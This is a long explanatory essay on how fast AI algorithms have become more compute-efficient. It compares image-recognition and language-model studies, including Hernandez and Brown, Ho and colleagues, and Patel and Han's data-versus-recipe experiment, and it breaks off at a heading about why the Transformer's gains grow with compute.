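EfficientNet's designers used a program to search through many possible structures instead of designing one by hand. They also worked out how to enlarge a network by increasing its depth, width and image resolution together. EfficientNet was 1.8 times as efficient as ShuffleNet v2 at AlexNet's accuracy. However, the 44-fold figure counts only the compute used in the final training run, not in the search.

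Nobody has established how much each idea contributed, but the gains don't multiply. Multiplying the 14-fold gain from batch normalisation by the 4.3-fold gain from GoogLeNet's sparsity would give about 60-fold, yet ShuffleNet v2, which uses both ideas and residual connections, gained only 25-fold.

### Did the gains come early or evenly?

The dates and compute figures give these rates between record holders:

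| Period | Gain | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| June 2012 to September 2014 | 4.3 | 1.89 |
| September 2014 to April 2017 | 2.6 | 1.44 |
| April 2017 to May 2019 | 4.0 | 1.93 |
| Whole period | 44 | 1.72 |

These rates suggest a fast start, a lull and a recovery, but six data points are too few to tell that pattern from a gentle slowdown. ShuffleNet appeared only eleven weeks after MobileNet and nearly doubled the gain. If the middle period ends with ShuffleNet instead, the rate for that period rises to 1.75x a year and the rate afterwards falls to 1.50x, which looks like a gentle slowdown. Progress in every period was at least slightly faster than Moore's Law (1.41x a year), so the overall lead doesn't come from a single breakthrough.

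The gains also took more and more effort. Hernandez and Brown cite estimates that yearly private investment in AI startups grew from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and they think rising investment was probably important for keeping up the pace.

### The effect of a low target

AlexNet's accuracy was a modest goal by 2015, which favoured small networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet, both designed for phones. ResNet-50, one of the most influential networks of the decade, needed twice as much compute as GoogLeNet to reach that accuracy and never held the record for the least compute. VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet itself.

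Hernandez and Brown showed that much of ResNet's poor result came from its size. When they shrank ResNet-50 with EfficientNet's scaling rule, it became 2.1 times as efficient at the target. That would make it about 4.7 times as efficient as AlexNet, slightly better than GoogLeNet. Researchers were mostly building larger networks to reach higher accuracy from 2014 to 2017, so the flat stretch in the record over those years doesn't mean they had stopped inventing things.

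A harder target should therefore give a fairer test, and Hernandez and Brown used one, ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9%. They report that EfficientNet-B1 reached it about four years later with a tenth of the compute, and that efficiency doubled every 17 months. These figures are inconsistent, because a 10-fold gain in four years is a doubling every 14 months. The discrepancy is larger with OpenAI's list, where the compute figures for the two networks differ by a factor of 23.

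The gain can be recalculated from the number of passes and the operation count for EfficientNet-B1 in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021). If ResNet-50 trained for the standard 90 passes, the gain is only about 7-fold. A 7-fold gain over four years matches a 17-month doubling time, so that doubling time may be more accurate than the 10-fold figure printed beside it. Either way, this comparison covers only one pair of networks, so it can't show that the target makes no difference.

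### Translation, Go and Dota

Hernandez and Brown found faster gains outside image recognition. The largest was in English-to-French translation, where the 2017 Transformer matched seq2seq, a 2014 system built from LSTMs, with 61 times less compute. They estimated that training seq2seq took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Fully training the smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and it reached seq2seq's score about a fifth of the way through.

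The 61-fold figure probably overstates the advantage of the Transformer's design, because part of the saving came from using one network instead of several. The seq2seq entry was an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose predictions are combined. The Transformer's gain over GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system, was 9-fold in about a year.

The results from the two games are even weaker evidence. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, matched the earlier AlphaGo Zero at Go with an eighth of the compute about a year later. OpenAI retrained its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, to the same skill with a fifth of the compute only two months later. But the original had trained for ten months while the game's rules changed roughly every two weeks, so some of its compute went into adapting to new versions. In each case, one team improved its own recent system. The Dota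 result implies that efficiency doubled every 25 days, which couldn't have lasted, and Hernandez and Brown advise against comparing the rates for games with the one for image recognition.

### A statistical estimate

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, extended an existing collection of 124 published vision models and fitted a formula for accuracy to it, without retraining any models. They excluded later copies of older networks, which Hernandez and Brown relied on, and any models produced by architecture search.

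Accuracy here is top-1, meaning that the network's single best guess must be right. The formula is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. C is effective compute and D is effective data, both on a logarithmic scale:

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

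Compute and images are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used. For AlexNet, every term except the constants is zero, and the formula gives an accuracy of 61%. For a 2019 network with the same compute and data, it gives 77%, with the whole increase coming from the year terms.

In the formula for C, doubling compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, and a year of progress adds 0.159. Each year is therefore worth about one and a half doublings of compute, so the required compute halves about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu then refitted the formula to many random resamples of their data and got an average halving time of nine months.

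The study estimates that algorithmic progress halved the compute needed every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, a nine-month halving time gives a gain of about 650-fold. A 25-month halving time gives only a 10-fold gain, slightly less than the 11-fold gain from Moore's Law, while a 4-month halving time gives a gain of about 2 million-fold. Algorithms therefore probably outpaced Moore's Law, but the study does not rule out that the two improved at about the same rate.

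Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that their estimate is faster than Hernandez and Brown's partly because AlexNet's accuracy is such an easy target. Their own sensitivity test casts doubt on this:

| Top-1 accuracy required | Estimated halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

Erdil and Besiroglu emphasise that the choice of target can change the answer tenfold, but nearly all of that change comes from the last row, where early networks would need implausibly large amounts of compute. At 60%, close to AlexNet's level, the formula still gives less than eight months, compared with Hernandez and Brown's 16. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from the method or the choice of models. Erdil and Besiroglu's other explanation is that their estimate includes improvements in GPU software, which could matter for the models whose compute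 they inferred from training time.

They also divided the credit for higher accuracy among algorithms, compute and data. Each factor's share depends on the order in which the factors enter the calculation, so they averaged over every possible order using Shapley values, a method from game theory.

| Improvement | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
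| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |

ViT-e is a very large Vision Transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a language model processes tokens. In the table, the share of progress due to algorithms falls over time because compute and data grew so much. This doesn't show that invention slowed, because the formula assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate every year. Erdil and Besiroglu say their data are too poor to show whether the pace changed.

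As in Hernandez and Brown's study, "algorithms" here means more than architecture. The year terms also include the effects of better learning-rate schedules and data augmentation (altering photographs to get more training use out of them).

### Was this unusually fast?

The older benchmark, that hardware accounts for 50 to 100% of the gain, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013). Grace estimated overall progress in each field and subtracted the approximate contribution of faster computers. Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year on the standard Elo rating scale for four decades, and Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. Hardware seemed to account for around half of the progress in both, though the chess data were very noisy.

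Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain represents about 1.6 times as many doublings as the 11-fold gain from Moore's Law. If image recognition had stayed within Grace's range, seven years of better algorithms would have produced a gain of between 3-fold and 11-fold. Image recognition algorithms therefore improved quickly in the 2010s by historical standards, although commercial optimisation software had improved even faster.

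Grace warned that such figures are likely to be optimistic, because people notice and report problems where progress is fast. Programs for SAT, a standard logic problem, improved by only 5 to 15% a year in competitions, where organisers set the test in advance. Researchers who picked SAT problems after the fact found much faster progress. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a broader survey by Sherry and Thompson (2021), in which about half of algorithm families had hardly improved.

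The same bias affects ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown deliberately chose tasks that had attracted heavy investment and on which everyone agreed progress had been large. Their result describes AI's successes in the 2010s and doesn't measure the field's average rate of progress.

### Operations saved and time saved

Even a reliable 44-fold cut in operations wouldn't have made training 44 times faster on the same chips. MobileNet's separate filters perform only nine multiplications with each number they read, so a GPU can spend much of its time waiting for data from memory. *Which Transformer to Favor* (Nauen, Palacio and colleagues, 2023) compared vision models on identical hardware and found that operation counts had a correlation of 0.72 with training time, but only 0.48 with the time needed to run the finished model. Hernandez and Brown chose to count operations because arithmetic, not memory,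 had usually been the limit in their own research.

The 11-fold figure for hardware also leaves out the move to 16-bit tensor cores. With that move included, GPU prices imply a roughly 80-fold gain over seven years, which would put hardware ahead. It is debatable whether using 16-bit numbers counts as a hardware gain, since researchers first had to learn how to train networks with them.

### Did the pace last after 2019?

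There seems to be no later measurement of the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. OpenAI invited other researchers to submit new records, but when it last updated the list, in June 2020, EfficientNet was still the latest entry. That may only mean that nobody bothered to submit a newer one.

Desislavov and colleagues instead compared the accuracy of networks that use about as many operations per photograph as AlexNet. These networks' top-1 accuracy rose from 57% in 2012 to 71% in 2017 and 79% in 2019. This different measure supports the trend for the 2010s, but the most recent network in the group also dates from 2019.

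*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) records that the fastest time to train an ImageNet classifier in the MLPerf contest fell from 6.2 minutes in December 2018 to 47 seconds in July 2020. The contest required all entrants to use the same type of residual network, and they used far more chips each year, so new architectures did not cause the speedup.

The best evidence on later designs comes from Nauen and colleagues, who used the same procedure to train more than 45 models, most of them billed as more efficient successors to the original Vision Transformer of 2020. No other model beat the original on both accuracy and any one of training time, training memory or running speed. The original fell behind only on the memory needed to run the trained model.

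Better training did help. The small Vision Transformer scored 79.8% under an earlier procedure and 82.5% in this comparison, which used a newer procedure and more data. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) notes that ResNets, an older design, reach accuracy similar to Vision Transformers when researchers train them with modern methods. These comparisons suggest that after 2020, vision researchers gained more from better training and more data than from changes to the Vision Transformer's structure, but they don't give a yearly rate that could extend the 16-month trend.

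## How fast have language models become more efficient, and how much of that is architecture?

The compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance has probably fallen by a factor of several each year, which is faster than Moore's Law. But most of that fall doesn't seem to come from architecture. Once the Transformer was in use, later changes to models and training methods improved efficiency by perhaps 1.2x to 1.3x a year, a little less than the 1.41x of Moore's Law. Both claims are shaky, because the total comes from statistics on models that other people trained, and the split comes from one set of small experiments and some informed guesswork.

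### A time trend in published models

The most quoted figure is that the required compute halves about every eight months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated this from existing results for about 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, mostly taken from published papers. For 231 of these models, they knew the date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the perplexity on at least one of three standard tests. Two of the tests use Wikipedia articles, and the third, Penn Treebank, uses mostly newspaper text. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper, which excluded about 50 of the 231.

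They started from a scaling law for Transformers:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the floor no model can get below. The other letters are constants to fit. To add time, Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms make each parameter and each token count for more every year, at a steady rate. N becomes N × e^(pt) and D becomes D × e^(qt), where t is the time in years. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate p + q. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version drops E, which they couldn't estimate precisely from the data, and fits separate values of A and B for each test.

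The rates p and q are each a yearly rate of improvement divided by an exponent. In the fitted formula, the part of the loss due to limited data falls as data grow, with an exponent of 0.040, and also falls by about 3.6% a year. Dividing 0.036 by 0.040 gives 0.90, so tokens become e^0.90, or about 2.5, times as effective each year. The same division for parameters gives only 0.06. The two rates add up to 0.96, so compute becomes 2.6 times as effective each year and the amount required halves every 8.7 months.

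When the team refitted the formula to random resamples of the data, they got a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, with a range from 1.8x to 6.3x, so even the slow end is faster than Moore's Law. A cruder check, which looked for later models that matched an older one with less compute, gave similar halving times: 6 months for the performance of GPT-2, 7 for DeepMind's Gopher and 15 for Nvidia's Megatron-LM.

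In a 2026 post for Epoch AI, the first author, Anson Ho, gives a less certain estimate of 3x a year, with an interval of 1.5x to 64x after an update to the data. The lower end is now barely above Moore's Law. He also warns against relying much on the split between data and parameters. The fit suggests that nearly all the gain came from better use of data, but small changes to the procedure sometimes reversed this, and only the total was stable.

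### How much the study gives to compute, algorithms and the Transformer

Assuming a constant rate of progress, Ho and colleagues calculate that better algorithms improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. By comparison, Moore's Law gives a 32-fold increase over ten years. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold, so effective compute, which combines both gains, grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, somewhat more than half of that growth came from the increase in training compute.

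The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation. No comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, which is unsurprising because nobody in 2014 trained an early design with a huge amount of compute. According to the paper, its results aren't compelling evidence that anyone could now match a very large model with a tiny one.

The authors also used Shapley values, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for vision, to divide the credit for lower perplexity between particular pairs of models:

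| Step | Larger models and more data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| LSTM (2016) to Transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher | 87% | 13% |

As in the vision study, algorithms get a smaller share in the later rows because compute grew so much, so the smaller share doesn't show that invention slowed. When the rate of progress was allowed to change once, at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020, estimated progress was faster after the change for every year chosen, but the difference was large only for 2017.

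Architecture appears separately in only one calculation, in which Ho and colleagues refitted the formula with an extra factor for Transformers. They found that Transformers lower the reducible part of the loss by 4.6%. Loss falls so slowly with compute that achieving the same reduction through compute alone would take 7.2 times as much, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. On a logarithmic scale, 7.2-fold is about a fifth of 22,000-fold, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

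The other named improvement is a rule for dividing a compute budget between parameters and data, which DeepMind published in 2022 and named after its Chinchilla model. The paper estimates the gain at 1.75x for a model the size of GPT-2 and 4x for one the size of Google's much larger PaLM. Even if we divide 22,000 by both 7.2 and 4, a gain of more than 700-fold remains, or about 1.9x a year for ten years, that isn't attributed to any particular invention.

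Some of the remainder may also be due to the Transformer, because the calculation treats its advantage as nearly constant, while Gundlach and colleagues find that it grows with compute. Some may come from longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). The authors roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10 to 60% as large as the reduction from all algorithmic progress. Some must come from better training text, because the formula cannot distinguish a better use of data from better data.

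### The problem of differences between laboratories

The time term assumes that the quality of algorithms depends only on the date, so a university group and a leading company publishing in the same year would have equally good methods. That assumption is questionable, and Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that it can bias the result in either direction.

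If the best-funded laboratories, which train on the most data, also have the best methods, then progress was faster than the study found. Both advantages lower these laboratories' losses, but the formula includes only the amount of data, so it attributes the whole effect to data and the estimate of the exponent β is too high. The estimated yearly gain is then too low, because it is the time coefficient divided by β.

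The estimate is too high in the opposite case, where laboratories with better methods use less data and compute. Whitfill plausibly suggests that a company whose algorithms already put it ahead has less need to pay for an enormous training run.

Whitfill ran a simulation with the study's actual dates and dataset sizes and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and the hidden quality of the algorithms was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much laboratories differ, which nobody knows, and Whitfill advises against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

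A second comparison, with controlled experiments, is more damaging. These experiments vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed, so this bias can't affect them, and they give a β of about 0.37. The 2024 study's estimate was 0.040, about a ninth of that. Dividing the study's time coefficient, 0.036, by the experimental exponent gives about 0.10, which means a token becomes worth only 1.1 times as much each year instead of 2.5 times. Software progress would then be much slower than Moore's Law. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, concedes that it is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

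The full ninefold correction is probably too large. By Whitfill's formula, differences between laboratories could explain the whole gap only if a laboratory with ten times as much data as its rivals in the same year got about one-eighth as much out of each token. It is hard to believe that laboratories with more data are so much less skilled, but the tests could produce a similar pattern, because a small model trained on the Wikipedia articles that come with a test will learn more per token about that test than a large model trained on the general web.

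Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and offered a different explanation. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and over most of that range the published scaling laws with high and low exponents have similar slopes. This helps explain the gap but doesn't make the estimate more reliable, because if the data are too limited to distinguish the two exponents, they are also too limited to determine the rate of progress.

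### Estimates from newer models

Perplexity on old Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to whether a model can write software or solve a mathematics problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. Few models have taken all the same tests, but the tests overlap enough to link them. The formula is

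score = σ(s × (C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is a slope for each benchmark. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty.

The team then related capability to training compute:

C = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b covers everything else, including data. They estimated k from three generations of Llama, Meta's open language models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the required compute fell about sixfold a year.

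Others have found even faster rates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, looks at models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. To do this, it draws a line through the models that reached a given level with the least compute so far.

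| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x–64x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining, from 2023 | 6x | 1x–50x |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catch-up, including post-training, 2023–2025 | 16x–60x | |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess for all training | 10x | 2x–50x |

The last row is a personal judgement that Ho says might change from day to day, and its range is an 80% interval. The rows measure different things, so they can't show that progress sped up. For instance, post-training includes teaching models to reason at length, which the 2024 study leaves out.

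### Why the range is so wide

To estimate a rate of progress, researchers need each model's release date, its training compute and a score comparable across years. Companies often keep training compute secret, and almost nobody publishes the compute used in post-training. Benchmarks also become too easy within a year or two. Ho's 2025 analysis began with 179 models, but its estimate of k comes from twelve, four from each of three Llama generations.

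That estimate matters a great deal because k is the divisor in an exponent. The first Llama models give a k of 0.18 and an efficiency gain of 5x a year. Llama 2 gives 0.20 and 4x, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20x. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the last figure but had no strong reason to leave it out.

A deeper difficulty is that compute and algorithms improved at the same time. Later models usually have more of both, so statistics alone can't easily show which one helped. In the 2025 paper, different analyses of the same collection of models gave very different estimates of efficiency growth. Estimating k from all models at once, which credits compute with some of the benefit of better algorithms, gave 2.7x a year. Fitting compute and time together in an ordinary regression gave 20x a year.

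Fitting a trend to models of similar capability avoids some of these assumptions but leaves very few data points. In the 2025 paper, this approach gave estimates from 2x to 400x a year, depending on the level of capability. It can also produce absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 5¹², or roughly 240 million-fold, over a year.

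Benchmarks also overstate progress when developers train for them. The 2025 paper found a small but statistically insignificant advantage on benchmarks that leading companies report. Ho thinks the effect is real but modest, because models' skills partly carry over to other tasks.

Despite all this, Ho believes that efficiency improves several-fold a year, because different methods keep producing estimates in that range. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho was the first author of two of the main studies and none of the methods fully separates the effect of compute from that of everything that improved alongside it. A direct comparison offers some support. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier and scored much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this difference, Ho calculates an efficiency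 gain of 2x to 5x a year.

### Better data and distillation

An efficiency gain of 10x a year is hard to explain by changes in the models' design. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, appeared almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer one should be about a million times as efficient. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts and a newer form of attention, the step that relates words to one another, but as Ho points out in the post for Epoch AI, the two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

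Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from improvements in data, and Ho considers his the best case for this view. Forecasters usually measure compute and call everything left over "algorithmic", whereas Millidge wants to count data separately. In his experience, few purely algorithmic ideas of recent years had a large effect, while developers moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected text, synthetic exercises and material that they pay experts to write. Surge AI, a company that supplies such material, has had revenue of over $1 billion.

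Millidge's best example is Qwen3, an Alibaba model from 2025. Its architecture and training setup are practically identical to those of Llama 2, from 2023, yet it performs far better. But Qwen3 was trained on more data as well as better data, which takes more compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. Some of the gain also comes from training on material that resembles benchmark questions. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's data included vast numbers of artificial problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Millidge grants that Llama 2 may well be better on material that benchmarks don't cover, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

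Distillation can produce even larger savings. A developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, which is often much easier than learning the same skills from raw text. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 3% of the training compute, a saving of more than 30-fold. That calculation excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing model, but not the compute needed to reach a capability that no model has yet. It therefore inflates estimates of catch-up progress more than estimates of progress in the leading models.

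Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 6x a year in their main analysis, which excluded known distilled models, and 5x when they included those models. These estimates don't show that distillation accounts for most of the measured gain. The test is imperfect, because companies don't always disclose distillation, and even a leading model may have learned partly from another one.

### An experiment that separates data from models

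Millidge suggested training old and new designs on old and new data, with compute held fixed, to see where the gains come from. Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public collection of text. A recipe includes the architecture, the optimiser, the initial parameter values and the learning-rate schedule. The oldest recipe came from GPT-2 and the newest from OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a trained filter to keep the pages most likely to improve a model.

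Patel and Han trained combinations of these from scratch at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each budget, they looked for the best balance between model size and the amount of training text. They compared the results using OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. They couldn't rank the results by loss, because a model has an advantage on text like its own training data. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or collection needed to match an older one's score.

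At the largest budget, the gains over six years were as follows. The combined total is calculated from its yearly rate.

| | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model recipes | 3.7x | 1.24x |
| Newer data | 12.0x | 1.51x |
| Both together | about 15x | 1.57x |
| Moore's Law, for comparison | 8x | 1.41x |

Better data, unlike better models, improved efficiency faster than Moore's Law. Architecture is only one part of a recipe, so it must have contributed less than 3.7x, unless some of the other changes reduced efficiency. However, the experiment does not measure the gain from moving from LSTMs to Transformers, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer.

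The newest recipe with the newest data is about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair, well short of the 44 times that multiplying the two gains would give. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding an effect for the recipe and an effect for the data explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Measured in compute, though, either the gains overlap a good deal or the conversion from scores to compute distorts them. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is therefore a rough guide to their relative importance.

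The scores are also noisy. At the largest budget, the GPT-NeoX recipe scored worse than the older GPT-2 recipe, although its loss was better. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, did much worse than OpenWebText, probably because those texts don't help much with everyday multiple-choice questions. A coding test might have reversed that result. Patel and Han carefully tuned only the learning rate, and for OLMo-2 they used Ai2's published settings for small models. If those settings were better than the ones for the other recipes, even 3.7x is too high.

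Other choices probably made the gain from models look too small. Every run used the same tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens, so the measured gain excludes improvements to tokenizers and to the handling of long texts. It also excludes changes that make a finished model cheaper to run.

Scale is the largest uncertainty. A budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP is a millionth of the 10²⁵ that Ho and colleagues took as typical of leading models in 2024. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. Large models need so much text that strict filtering would force developers to repeat the same pages dozens of times, which can be worse than using a larger, less selective collection. Some improvements to models also matter only in large runs. Data might therefore have a much smaller lead at the frontier, or none.

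Patel and Han also think compute efficiency is a poor measure of what model research achieved. As runs grow, training can become unstable, chips can run out of memory and communication between them can slow the run. Mixtures of experts, FlashAttention and new ways of placing normalisation layers helped developers overcome such problems. An invention that prevents a run of 10²⁵ FLOP from failing may save no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the run would have succeeded anyway. Its benefit is then usually counted as growth in compute rather than as algorithmic progress.

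The gains from better data may be hard to repeat. Most of the newer collections are selected from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and once developers have found its best pages, further searching will yield little. Synthetic text might provide further gains, but the experiment didn't test it.

### What is left for architecture

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes arrives at a similar figure for models by combining estimates for known inventions. He allows 2x for mixtures of experts, or perhaps 3x with the refinements in DeepSeek-V3. Five smaller changes, including newer activation functions and position encodings, together come to less than 1.5x. He allows another 2x for ideas that nobody has measured. The product is about 9x, so he puts the total since 2018 at less than 10x, or around 30% a year. This total excludes the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule.

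A rate of 1.3x a year is close to Patel and Han's 1.24x, but the agreement shouldn't carry too much weight. Several of Byrnes's figures come from the small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, and the final 2x is a guess. His total, like Patel and Han's, covers more than architecture. Even so, two quite different methods put the gain from models after the Transformer slightly below Moore's Law and far below 3x a year.

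It is less clear what accounts for the gap. Even with data included, Patel and Han's combined gain of 1.57x is only about half the 3x that Ho's 2024 study found. They attribute the difference to the small scale of their runs, the fixed context length and the choice of benchmark. Byrnes thinks the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM.

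Byrnes is also sceptical of a higher estimate from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has far more experience of training these models. Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving by about 4x a year. Byrnes reckons that this implies at least a 3,000-fold improvement over seven years, even if the rate was lower in earlier years, and he can't account for that much with the list of known inventions. He suspects that some of it is hardware progress counted twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys many more chips, and the extra communication between them cuts this to 40%. Its engineers rewrite the software to get back to 60%, which makes training 1.5 times as fast, and the company might reasonably record that as an algorithmic gain. But if it also counts the new chips at 60% of their peak speed when it measures the growth in compute, it has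 counted the same 1.5x twice.

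## Why do the largest architectural gains appear only with more compute?

Some network designs make better use of extra compute than others, so their advantage grows as training runs get bigger. The Transformer seems to be one of them. Gundlach and colleagues found it about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM in very small runs, and their fitted curves imply an advantage of more than a thousandfold at the compute of a typical notable model of 2023. The direction of this effect is fairly well supported, but its size is not, because the estimate extends the curves far beyond the compute of any LSTM they trained.

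### How the two designs process text

An LSTM reads one token at a time. It carries two lists of numbers from each token to the next: a cell, which is its long-term memory, and a hidden state, which is the part of that memory it shares with the rest of the network. Each new token changes them in three steps:

1. The forget gate multiplies every number in the cell by a value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the number and a value of 0 erases it.
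2. The layer works out new numbers from the current token and the previous hidden state, and the input gate sets how much of each to add to the cell.
3. The output gate sets how much of the cell goes into the new hidden state, which the network uses to predict the next token.

A Transformer draws on earlier tokens directly instead of keeping a running memory of them. Each layer turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, then adds up their values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query better. A small network then processes the result for each token separately. Information from 100 tokens back arrives in a single step, whereas in an LSTM it has to pass through 100 updates, each of which can erase or overwrite it.

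Attention adds little computation when the context is short. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) count the multiplications in each kind of layer. A Transformer layer of width u needs about 12u² multiplications per token, plus 2nu to attend over n tokens. At a width of 256 and a context of 128 tokens, attending to the context adds only about 8% more multiplications.

Neither Droppo and Elibol nor Gundlach and colleagues tested why LSTMs benefit less from scale. A plausible reason is that an LSTM's memory has a fixed size, so it has to discard some information before processing the later text that might require it. This should matter more in a large model, because it has already learned the easy, short-range patterns and can improve mainly by using rarer and more distant ones.

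LSTMs are also harder to train. The error signal must travel back through every later token to correct how the network processed an early one, and it tends to fade on the way. Developers usually cut it off after a set number of tokens to save memory. Gundlach and colleagues cut it off after 32, while their Transformers could learn directly from all 128 tokens in a passage. The 32-token limit was a choice, so some of the LSTM's disadvantage in their experiments may not be inherent in the design.

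The Transformer has another advantage that doesn't appear in these measurements. During training it can process every token in a passage at once, whereas an LSTM must finish each token before starting the next, which leaves much of a modern chip idle. The idle time makes training slower but doesn't add operations, so a comparison in FLOP understates how much the switch to Transformers helped in practice.

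### Individual improvements are small

Gundlach and colleagues first looked for the gains in individual components. They trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. This was the lowest loss that every version could reach, but it is still high. It corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, which means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely tokens.

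| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each step instead of after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW optimiser instead of the older SGD | 1.67x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm instead of the older LayerNorm | 1.09x |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05x |

Every change in the table gained less than 2x, and together the tested changes gained less than 10x. The researchers also found that papers introducing an invention usually report a larger gain than later papers that test it alongside others.

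The gains also overlap. If the separate gains multiplied, a "Retro" Transformer, with four components reverted to versions close to those of 2017, would be 3.55 times less efficient than the modern one. Fitted scaling curves show a difference of only 1.33x, but a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7x, so the size of the overlap is uncertain. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x.

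Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern design are suited to each other, so an old part does worse in a new network than it did in its original one. If so, totals reached by multiplying published gains are probably too high, including the 9x that Byrnes calculated for the years since 2018.

### Why the gain grows

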